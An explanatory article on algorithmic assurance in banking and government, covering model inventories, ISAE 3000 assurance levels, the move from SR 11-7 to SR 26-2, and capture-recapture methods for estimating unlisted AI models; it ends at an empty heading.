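# Algorithmic assurance: model inventories, pre-deployment evaluation, recurring adversarial testing and immutable logs

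## What assurance is and what the four components contribute

Algorithmic assurance is the practice of checking what an organisation claims about the algorithms it uses to make decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* lists credit, jobs and college admission among the decisions that algorithms are taking over from people. People usually cannot see how a decision against them was made. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application, and the applicant or a regulator suspects an error. They will want to know which model made the decision, whether anyone had tested that version for this purpose, whether it was still sound when it made the decision, and whether the bank could have altered the record since.

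An organisation can keep evidence ready for each question. It maintains a model inventory, which identifies each model and records its owner, version, purpose and risks. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a named version against stated criteria before the organisation decides whether to use it and within what limits. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is an authorised search for inputs or conditions that make a system fail, and repeating it shows whether the earlier result still holds. A tamper-evident log preserves a record of what the system did and lets a checker detect later changes to that record.

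Answering one of these questions may take more than one component. An inventory may list the right model even though an outside vendor has changed it without telling the bank. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) therefore proposes that banks log the vendor's model identifier and version for every output of the live system. Without that entry, a bank could attribute a sudden change in its fraud-screening results to a change in fraudsters' behaviour when the vendor had updated the model.

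### The parts of an assurance engagement

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, reached by checking evidence against criteria set beforehand. Many of the definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cover only security controls. The most general, from the standard ISO/IEC 15026-1:2019, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a statement about a model, system or organisation that evidence can support, contradict or leave undecided. For example, "Every model that decided a consumer loan in March had passed the bank's accuracy test before it went live" is a claim because a single untested model would refute it, while "Our AI is responsible" is too vague to qualify.

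Accountants have a detailed procedure for checking claims of this kind. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, such as compliance with a law. An engagement under the standard has at least three parties. The responsible party, the bank in our example, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner examines it and signs a report. The intended users, perhaps a regulator and the bank's customers, rely on that report. The work is an attestation engagement if the bank's staff test the models and the practitioner checks their results, and a direct engagement if the practitioner runs the tests.

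Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the users must have access to them. Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different practitioners apply them in similar circumstances. Even good criteria leave room for choice. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. A lending model could likewise pass a test of overall accuracy and fail a test of accuracy for first-time borrowers, which is a good reason to fix the criteria before anyone sees the results.

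Evidence is the information that the practitioner uses to reach a conclusion. Sufficiency refers to its quantity and appropriateness to its quality, and the practitioner has to consider evidence against the claim as well as evidence for it. The practitioner looks for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large enough to matter to the users. If a bank runs forty-one models, an inventory that describes forty of them perfectly can still be materially misstated because it omits one.

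The practitioner states the conclusion in a written report. The conclusion is qualified ("except for ...") if a problem is limited in reach and adverse if it is pervasive. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement, so a bank that kept no logs is unlikely to get an unqualified conclusion about what its models did.

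### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the entity "has complied, in all material respects" with a law. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach. In the bank's case, limited assurance might involve interviewing the head of model risk and reading summaries of tests. Reasonable assurance would more likely involve sampling loan decisions, tracing each to a model version, and checking whether the bank's controls operated.

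Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because practitioners examine samples and use judgement, and most of their evidence is, in the IAASB's phrase, "persuasive rather than conclusive". They ordinarily cannot quantify the level of assurance they have reached. They are not allowed to switch from a reasonable to a limited assurance engagement just because they could not obtain the evidence for the stronger conclusion.

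Readers can easily take a limited-assurance conclusion to mean more than it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, gives a sample conclusion for the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels. In it, the auditors report that they evaluated a system for three weeks through an API, the interface through which other software calls a model, and found no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Without the length of the evaluation and the type of access, a reader could not judge how thorough the search was. This is why the IAASB expects a limited-assurance report to describe the work done in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report does.

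Computer security has a finer scale of assurance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the idea that one structure of claims can be supported by increasingly rigorous and independent evidence. It borrows this idea from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

### Internal and external review

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) counts a review as internal if the audited organisation performs it, or hires contractors to do so without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. An external reviewer either has no contract with the organisation or is paid under rigorous safeguards, so hiring a consultant does not by itself make a review external. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party more broadly,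 as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on its face would include a colleague from another department. *Measure*, part of NIST's guidance on AI risk, accepts either internal experts who were not front-line developers or independent assessors.

Internal reviewers can see evidence that an outsider may never see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists what they would need, including unredacted red-team reports, the change history of training code, and records that show whether a deployment went ahead despite documented safety concerns. But a regulator has little reason to take a bank's word about its own work. Formal independence does not fully solve this problem. Commenters quoted in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warned that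 auditors can become captive to the companies that pay them.

External reviewers must also choose between running tests themselves and verifying the organisation's tests. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on verification. They grant that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, but argue that auditors who run the tests lose the distance they need to judge the tests' rigour. The argument has some merit, but verification leaves the auditor dependent on what the organisation chose to test. Lam and colleagues are also affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they have both experience of this work and a stake in it.

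### Prevention, monitoring and certification

*Assurance and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of NIST's catalogue of security controls, distinguishes security functionality, which covers the protective features themselves, from security assurance, the measure of confidence that those features work as intended. For example, a filter that blocks harmful outputs is a protective feature, and evidence that it works contributes to assurance. A system can have excellent filters but no assurance if nobody has checked them, and a check may instead provide strong evidence that the filters are poor.

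Monitoring tracks a system in operation and might raise an alarm when, for example, the approval rate jumps. Its readings become evidence for assurance once someone compares them with criteria to decide whether a claim is true.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets the requirements of a scheme. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), lists certification schemes, technical standards and repeatable audits as separate services. A certificate is usually based on assurance work, but it can remain in force after the facts behind it have changed. *The EU AI Act Has Teeth Now Comes the Hard Part*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, describes vendors updating the models underneath a company's services while the control "may still exist on paper". To address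 this, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes specifying in advance which changes end an assessment's validity.

The boundary between assurance and audit is less clear. Kim and colleagues treat an audit as a largely punitive look back at a system's outcomes, and assurance as constructive work throughout the system's life that also examines how people built it. Lam and colleagues speak of "assurance audits". The label matters little, but Kim and colleagues' attention to process raises the question of whether a good process yields a well-behaved system. They treat that causal link as a widely accepted premise and do not try to establish it. Their early testing covered a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and included interviews with six experts. It gives some reason to think that the method is usable and finds problems,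 but very little evidence about its long-term effect.

### Model, system and use case

A claim also has to be clear about whether it covers a model, a system or a use case. A model is the trained or specified algorithm. A system is the model together with its prompts, tools, data and controls. A use case is one purpose for which an organisation uses a system.

The bank might license a language model, give it written instructions and access to account records, and add a filter that strips account numbers from its replies. The licensed algorithm is the model, and the whole arrangement is the system. At first the bank might use the system to summarise complaints for staff, and a year later also let it choose which complaints deserve compensation. The model and the system would be unchanged, but the bank would have added a second use case, and it could learn almost nothing about it from the old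 test of summaries. If the bank then removed the filter, it would have a different system built on the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that even a brief audit should rule out the error of confusing an evaluation of a model with an evaluation of the surrounding system.

### Where the components come from

The four components developed in separate professions. Model inventories come from bank model risk management, which in the United States followed a 2011 letter called SR 11-7 until the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. Pre-deployment evaluation has its roots in software testing, where engineers codified verification and validation in the standard IEEE 1012. Red teams began as the groups that played the enemy in military exercises. Computer security then adopted the term for authorised attacks on an organisation's own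 defences, and Microsoft told the NTIA that it was extending the practice to the potential harms of AI systems. Secure audit logs come from cryptography, and Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee wrote a technical report on them in 1997, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. These traditions have begun to merge. *KYA* (2026), a design for a trust layer around autonomous software, cites Bellare and Yee, SR 11-7 and a framework for evaluating language models.

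"Algorithmic assurance layer" is a descriptive name for the package. It has no settled definition, and similar phrases have different meanings. Deloitte's *Algorithm Assurance Services* is a commercial offering. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026), the assurance layer is software that turns mixed test evidence into one current decision. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* defines AI assurance as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness. ISACA's article, which calls for inventories, testing, red-teaming and auditable evidence, comes closest to the package.

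### The argument for combining them

The case for keeping all four components runs as follows:

1. The organisation knows every model it has in use.
2. It has tested each one for its use.
3. It renews the testing as models and attackers change.
4. It keeps a trustworthy record of what the models did.
5. Therefore an outsider can check the organisation's claims about them.

Each of the first four steps is a claim that needs evidence, and a failure in one affects the others. Nobody schedules tests for a model that is missing from the inventory. A flawless test report for version 3 doesn't help if the log cannot show whether version 3 or version 4 rejected the applicant.

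Assurance needs the other components as well as testing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the classical principles for high-risk computer systems to AI and hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Results also go out of date. The IAASB suggests that a report on internal controls may need to warn readers that past effectiveness is no guide to future periods, because conditions change and compliance can slip. The software in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* therefore ties each result to the configuration that produced it and rejects stale results, keeping the verdict "inconclusive" until valid evidence arrives.

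The fifth step needs more than the first four, because outsiders cannot check records that the organisation keeps private. Lam and colleagues report that most algorithm audits publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. If an auditor checks the records on the public's behalf, the public has to trust the auditor instead, and somebody may then want to audit the auditor. Lam and colleagues call this problem the "regress of mistrust", a term they take from the accounting scholar Michael Power.

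Assurance also depends on which claims the organisation makes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of what software ran on a distant machine, so that applicants can contest a funding decision. The proposal does not cover discrimination, which depends on the training data and the scoring rubric. A rejected applicant could learn which version scored the application and confirm that the record was intact, but still not know whether the scoring was fair.

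## What a model inventory lists

A model inventory is an organisation's record of its models or AI uses. It should cover software the organisation bought as well as software it wrote. Banks use inventories to decide what to test and how thoroughly. An outside reviewer would use one to find the test report and log for a disputed decision.

Several other records are easy to confuse with a model inventory. A model registry is an engineering tool that stores trained model files and their versions, and it can show exactly which file engineers released into live use. It usually holds only models that the organisation's own engineers handle, so it would not include a model that a vendor runs on its own servers. A model card is a document about one model, written for people who might use it. A public register is an inventory that the organisation publishes, as US federal agencies do for their uses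 of AI. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, such as code libraries and their versions. Security teams can use these lists to find every program that contains a flawed library.

The bank's complaints system could appear in most of these. The registry might hold its output filter, the bill of materials might list its code libraries, and the model card might describe the licensed language model. The inventory would add that the bank uses the system to choose complaints for compensation, and name the manager responsible for that use.

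NIST has begun to standardise documents like model cards. Its draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers one template for datasets and another for models. The model template's eight main fields are identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Anyone who claims to follow the template must include the descriptors, which must let a reader determine whether a given model is the one described. Intended use, training and evaluation are optional, so a document could follow the main template and contain no test results. A more detailed default profile adds requirements, but organisations may replace it with another profile.

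The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. This excludes the rest of the system, including any second model that screens the first one's outputs. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that there is too little literature on documenting whole systems to standardise the practice, and that NIST found no principled basis for including some surrounding components and excluding others. A bank filling in an inventory cannot leave this problem to future work, because it has to decide now which components to list separately.

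### What counts as one entry

A model inventory can list an organisation's models, systems or use cases. The choice matters little for a scorecard that one team built for one kind of loan, but it matters a great deal when a model involves several teams or uses.

Suppose a bank uses one licensed language model in twelve products. If its inventory lists by model, there is one entry with one owner and one risk rating, even though one product drafts marketing emails and another flags customers for suspected fraud. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a similar error in finance, which it calls under-classification. In the early 2000s, the market and regulators for a time treated all AAA-rated paper as low risk, whether it was corporate debt or a slice of repackaged mortgage securities. Listing by use case gives the bank twelve entries with separate owners and ratings, but a reader might not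 notice that a single flaw in the model would affect every product. Listing by system puts products that share a system in one entry, which hides their different purposes.

The bank might also change the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that an operator gives a language model before any user writes to it. For example, it might replace "recommend compensation when in doubt" with "refer doubtful cases to staff". The model file would stay the same, so a list of models would show no change. A list of use cases might show none either, because the purpose is still to sort complaints. Only a list of systems would record a new version, so that somebody knows to ask whether the old tests still apply. If staff edit prompts every week, the bank should record new versions under the existing entry, since adding a new entry each time would soon make the inventory unreadable.

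A vendor can update a model without changing its name, and an inventory will not reveal the update whether it lists models, systems or purposes. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a vendor's product, and a bank cannot compute the hash of a file it does not hold. It can record the version identifier that the vendor reports, the date on which it last confirmed that identifier, and whether the contract requires the vendor to announce changes. If the vendor supplies no identifier, the entry should read "version unknown", so that a reviewer knows nobody can show that last year's test was run on the model now in use.

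AI agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out through other software, are harder still to inventory. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe agents that start subordinate agents and pass them instructions and credentials, often with nobody explicitly accountable for the chain. They point out that every step may have been authorised without anyone approving the combined effect.

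The bank's complaints agent might ask a second agent to look up an account and a third to pay a refund. All three could run on the same language model. A list of models would then have one entry and wouldn't mention the power to move money. A single entry for "handling complaints" would also leave out the payments agent, which another department's software might be calling too. A list of systems would have three entries, but it wouldn't show how the agents are connected unless each entry named the agents that its agent may call and those that may call it. It seems reasonable to give an agent its own entry if it has its own permissions or more than one caller. For subordinate agents that exist only for seconds, the entry can describe the type and its maximum permissions, and the log can record each instance.

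*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating the inventory from traces, the automatic records of each call to a model. A trace shows which model ran and which agent or pipeline triggered it, so it could expose the link between the complaints agent and the payments agent. However, somebody would still have to group thousands of calls into systems and uses, and traces don't show which uses the bank has forbidden.

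Spreadsheets are the last hard case. One that multiplies a balance by an interest rate hardly needs an entry. One that uses a regression to predict defaults is a model, despite its file format. A spreadsheet that rejects every applicant below a fixed income contains no statistics, so a list of models would probably omit it, although it could turn away more people than the regression. A list of use cases would be more likely to include it, because whoever compiles one starts by asking how the bank decides on loans.

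The use case is the best main unit for an inventory, because each use has its own purpose, owner and materiality. Each entry should link to separate records of the system version and the underlying model, so that a reviewer can find every use of a faulty model. But the boundaries of a use case are a matter of judgement. "Retail lending", for example, could be one use or ten. A workable rule is to split an entry when a different person would be responsible for part of it, or when errors in that part would have different consequences.

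### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

American banks had regulators' guidance to work from when they designed their inventories. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. All three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's examiners' booklet on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

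SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative technique that uses "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into numerical estimates. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the complexity requirement is new and that methods based on "mathematical" theories no longer count. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as the interest calculation in a spreadsheet, and deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so the fixed threshold for income is not a model. The spreadsheet with the regression is a borderline case, since it applies statistical theory but may not be complex.

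A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a machine-learning system that estimates the probability of default counts as a model.

The agencies then distinguish a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk depends on such things as complexity, assumptions and the quality of the data. Materiality combines two factors:

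- **Exposure** is the significance of the model's output to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the portfolio affected.
- **Purpose** is a qualitative judgement about what the model is for. The agencies generally regard a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks as riskier than one that does neither.

A simple scorecard used for four billion dollars of mortgages has low inherent risk but high materiality, while a complex neural network that forecasts demand in the staff canteen has high inherent risk but low materiality. A bank needs to know that a model exists even if it deems the model immaterial, but it may then do little more than identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

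Materiality in this sense mainly measures a model's importance to the bank. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and they define exposure in terms of the bank's own decisions. A small programme of hardship loans could be rated immaterial even though a wrong refusal might cause an applicant to lose their home. A bank that wants its inventory to be useful to customers or to a consumer regulator should also let serious effects on individuals raise a model's tier.

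The agencies call it "common industry practice" to keep a comprehensive set of information on models under development or in use. They say an effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand its model risks individually and in aggregate, and that the detail may vary with the complexity of the models. They do not list the fields it should contain, whereas SR 11-7 listed restrictions on use, sources of inputs, the date of the last update, the people responsible and the dates of validation. The new passage also does not mention recently retired models, which SR 11-7 included. That omission is a loss for anyone who later disputes a decision based on a retired model.

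The agencies also state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion.

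### Generative AI outside the guidance

The agencies say they left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". There are good arguments for a narrower scope. Orrick reports, citing industry feedback and recent comments by the OCC, that banks and examiners had been applying the old guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. In a submission to the White House's science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, listed a lack of regulatory clarity among the barriers to be prevented. Staff who no longer have to validate simple spreadsheets also have more time for the models that could do real damage. Validation methods designed for numerical estimates do not transfer easily to a system that writes text and changes every few months.

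The opposing worry is that generative systems will drop off banks' lists. Orrick advises banks to reassess their inventories, since the new definition may release some tools from full treatment, and to decide separately how to manage generative and agentic AI. A bank that lists only what the guidance calls a model would leave out its chatbot. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves. These systems may soon do important work. Quartz (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan planned to deploy, later that year, agents that could operate for hours without human intervention.

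The footnote partly answers this worry. It leaves generative AI out of the guidance, but says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks must still confront the risks. The arguments for the exclusion mostly oppose applying old validation methods to new systems. They give a bank little reason to leave those systems off a list, which takes much less work than validation and which the bank needs before it can choose any controls. Orrick gives no figures on whether banks have in fact removed generative systems.

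In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, covering generative and agentic systems. In May Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". In June Quartz still described the request as planned, and there was no public sign of it by early December 2026.

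The OCC published its own framework for examiners on 4 November 2026, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, and does not refer to machines that surpass humans. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the others. The framework suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the system is given and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This is a good argument for listing by use case, because SR 26-2's definition could exclude both systems.

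Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's suggestions for inventories. Before deployment and after material changes, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data it may reach and which actions it may take. The bank's inventory may link these limits to the system's ownership, provenance, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements. The framework creates no new expectations for banks and guides only the OCC's examiners.

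*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which excluded agentic AI.

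Some supervisors elsewhere define models more broadly. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, defines models as having qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if these are not models. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions includes AI and machine-learning methods in the definition in its Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. Under either definition, a bank would find it harder to argue that a chatbot or an automated rule does not belong in its inventory. Organisations that want certification under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, also need a structured inventory of AI systems, according to Bandara and colleagues.

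### A sample entry

The following invented entry covers the bank's use of its complaints system to recommend compensation. It combines the fields in the older US guidance with those needed for a vendor's language model.

| Field | Sample content | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | Use UC-0217, on system SYS-088, built on model MOD-031 | Find the same use in test reports and logs, and find other uses of the same model |
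| Version | System 4.2; vendor's model version 2026-09-14, last confirmed 1 December 2026 | Check whether the version in the log is the one that the bank tested |
| File hash | Hash of the prompt, filter and settings; none available for the vendor's model | Recompute the hash and detect an unrecorded change to the bank's own files |
| Owner | Head of Complaints; deputy named | Question someone with the authority to suspend the system |
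| Purpose | Recommend complaints for compensation; staff approve each payment | Judge whether the tests matched the actual use |
| Forbidden uses | Refusing compensation without staff review; any credit decision | Search the logs for breaches |
| Data | Complaint text and 24 months of account history, sent to the vendor's servers | Check permissions, and ask whether important groups or facts are missing |
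| Supplier | Vendor and contract number; 30 days' notice of model changes | Request the vendor's change notices and compare their dates with the version field |
| Connections | Called by the customer portal; may call the account-lookup agent, SYS-052 | Trace an error through the chain and look for calls that nobody approved |
| Materiality tier | High: 60,000 complaints a year; affects redress owed to customers | Challenge the rating, and check that the testing was as thorough as the tier demands |
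| Links to tests | Evaluation of version 4.2, 2 October 2026; adversarial test, 20 November 2026 | Read the results, and see which versions have none |
| Status | In use since 12 October 2026, for claims under $500 | Compare the approved limits with what the logs show |
| Retirement date | Planned for 31 March 2028; entry kept afterwards | Identify decisions made after the approved period, and investigate old ones |

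If an employee changes one word of the prompt, the file hash changes, and a reviewer who has the old value can tell that the file is different. But the reviewer can't use the hash to check the licensed model, so the bank has to rely on what the vendor says about it. For a scorecard that the bank built itself, the hash could cover the entire model.

A system's identifier must stay the same when its name, owner or version changes. If the bank assigns a new identifier whenever it reorganises its departments, a reviewer may see several short-lived systems with clean records instead of one system with a long history of faults. The bank should also never reuse an old identifier for a new system, because the old system's records could be mistaken for the new one's.

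Forbidden uses should have their own field, because a stated purpose is usually too general to rule anything out. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. For example, the purpose "recommend complaints for compensation" would not obviously stop a manager from using the same scores to decide which customers are too troublesome to keep. If the inventory explicitly prohibited that use, a reviewer could treat it as a breach without arguing about what the bank originally meant.

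The materiality field should give the reasons for the tier as well as the tier itself, so that a reviewer can check the rating. The reviewer can verify the figure of 60,000 complaints, and has grounds to ask for a new rating if that number doubles or the $500 limit rises.

Each additional field also has drawbacks. Amironesei and Dunietz note that more thorough documentation is harder to keep current, and that details useful to legitimate readers can also help attackers. To make entries easier to keep current, the bank could have software fill in versions and hashes, leaving people to maintain the purpose, the forbidden uses and the reasons for the tier. To limit what attackers learn, it could publish a shorter register without the connections and supplier details, and give the full entries only to reviewers who need them.

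## How to tell whether an inventory is complete and current

An inventory can fail in four ways. It may omit systems, and a reviewer can't detect this from a careful entry for another system, such as the bank's complaints system. An entry may leave required fields blank. It may be complete but out of date because the system changed after someone described it. Or the organisation may have moved a use into a lower-risk category, where it no longer has to answer questions about tests or appeals.

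US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, and these inventories have had all four problems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, had left some of its AI uses out of its inventory, including several tools that officials said were helping to build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries in the inventory didn't state the expected benefit. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the other two problems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, then disclosed in July 2026 that it had been running since June 2025. Customs and Border Protection moved a traveller identity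 system out of the "high-impact" category without giving a reason, and erased its earlier answers about safeguards.

A reviewer can spot blank fields by reading the inventory, but needs an earlier copy to notice a reclassification and some access to the system itself to notice that its entry is outdated. Someone also has to look elsewhere for models missing from the inventory.

### Finding unlisted models

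The simplest way to find models is to ask staff to declare them. Staff know what they use a system for, which software can rarely detect. But they may forget a tool, not think of it as AI, or keep quiet about using one without approval, which is known as shadow AI. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), an inspection of the US Department of Agriculture, concluded that nobody could verify that the department's list of 82 AI uses was complete, because the department relied solely on annual declarations. The inspectors warned that self-reporting can create "a false sense of security".

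Purchasing and billing records can reveal subscriptions that nobody declared. A monthly charge from a language-model vendor shows that someone at the bank is using the vendor's models, but not what they are using them for. These records miss free tools, models that staff built or downloaded, and AI features that a vendor adds to software the bank already pays for. They may also miss borrowed systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an earlier review of 20 federal agencies that employed law enforcement officers and owned or used facial recognition. Most of them did not track the systems they borrowed from state, local or private bodies.

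A network scan looks for traffic to the addresses of known AI services. A code scan searches the bank's software for machine-learning libraries, model files and calls to a model. Both can find systems whose owners have left the bank or never heard of the inventory, but neither will find an employee using a chatbot on a personal phone. A network scan also misses a model that a vendor runs on its own servers behind an ordinary web page, and a code scan covers only the code it can reach, which often excludes spreadsheets and vendors' products. Both scans would probably miss a rule that rejects every applicant below a fixed income, since it needs neither an AI service nor a machine-learning library.

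The bank can also make registration a condition of deployment, so that its release software blocks any system without a valid inventory number from launching or receiving credentials. This catches new models before they affect anyone, but misses models that were already running, tools that never pass through the release process, and new uses of a system that already has a number.

Somebody also has to enforce the rule. The Department of Agriculture required a security authorisation before any system went into operation. Yet its Office of Inspector General found that 73 of the 82 listed AI uses had started without one and were absent from the department's security records. The department has since promised a checklist for every technology purchase, which will include a check that the use is in the inventory. It also plans to check whether anyone has added AI to systems it authorised earlier.

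### Estimating how many models are still missing

A bank that has searched for its models in two ways can estimate how many both searches missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose that staff declare 120 models and a separate scan finds 80, of which 60 were also on the staff's list. The scan found 60 of the 120 declared models, or half. If it is equally good at finding undeclared models, then the 80 it found are half of all the bank's models, and the bank has about 160. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the general formula, in which the size of each list is multiplied together and divided by the overlap:

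N = (120 × 80) / 60 = 160

The two lists contain 120 + 80 − 60 = 140 different models, so about 20 are on neither. The staff's declarations would be about 75% complete. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and a standard 95% interval for the total number of models runs from about 146 to 174.

The estimate depends on four conditions. The lists must be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a model's chance of being on the other. Every model must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. The bank must match the lists correctly, and the set of models must not change between the two searches.

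A bank is likely to break the condition about equal chances, because some models are hard to find by any method. Suppose that it really has 200 models, half of them on its main servers and half in spreadsheets or small subscriptions:

| | Models that exist | Declared by staff | Found by scan | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main servers | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Spreadsheets and small subscriptions | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
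| All models | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 |

The bottom row has the same three list counts as before, so the formula still gives 160. But 60 models are on neither list, three times the estimated 20, and the true total of 200 is far outside the interval. If the lists were independent, they would share only 48 of the 200 models (120 × 80 / 200). They share 60 because the models that staff tend not to declare are also the ones the scan tends to miss. The formula divides by the overlap, so a larger overlap gives a lower estimate. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that lists can be dependent in this way even when neither search influences the other. The bias disappears if the chance of being listed varies from model to model for only one of the lists.

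If the bank can sort its models into the two groups, it can estimate each group separately. The formula gives 90 × 60 / 54 = 100 for the main servers and 30 × 20 / 6 = 100 for the rest, which add up to the correct total of 200. Even with sorting, the estimate leaves out models that neither method could ever find, such as chatbots that employees use on their own phones to process customers' letters and never admit to using.

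One search can also influence the other. *Legionnaires' disease*, a Belgian study of how completely doctors reported cases, took its second list from microbiologists who were themselves required to report cases to the first. The researchers warned that this could make the estimated number of cases too low and the reporting look more complete than it was. The bank's estimate would also be skewed if its scanning team used the staff's declarations to decide where to look. If the team searched only the departments that had declared little, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

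Matching errors can be just as serious. If the bank fails to recognise 10 of the 60 shared models because the lists use different names, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 192. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) notes that matching must usually be perfect for the estimate to be unbiased. Because staff declare purposes and scans find files and network addresses, the bank must convert both lists to the same unit before matching them.

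A third list, such as billing records, would help the bank test whether the other two are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason. If the bank has only two lists and has matched them carefully, it should treat 160 as closer to a minimum than to a best guess, because different searches tend to miss the same hidden tools.

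### What reviewers found in US federal inventories

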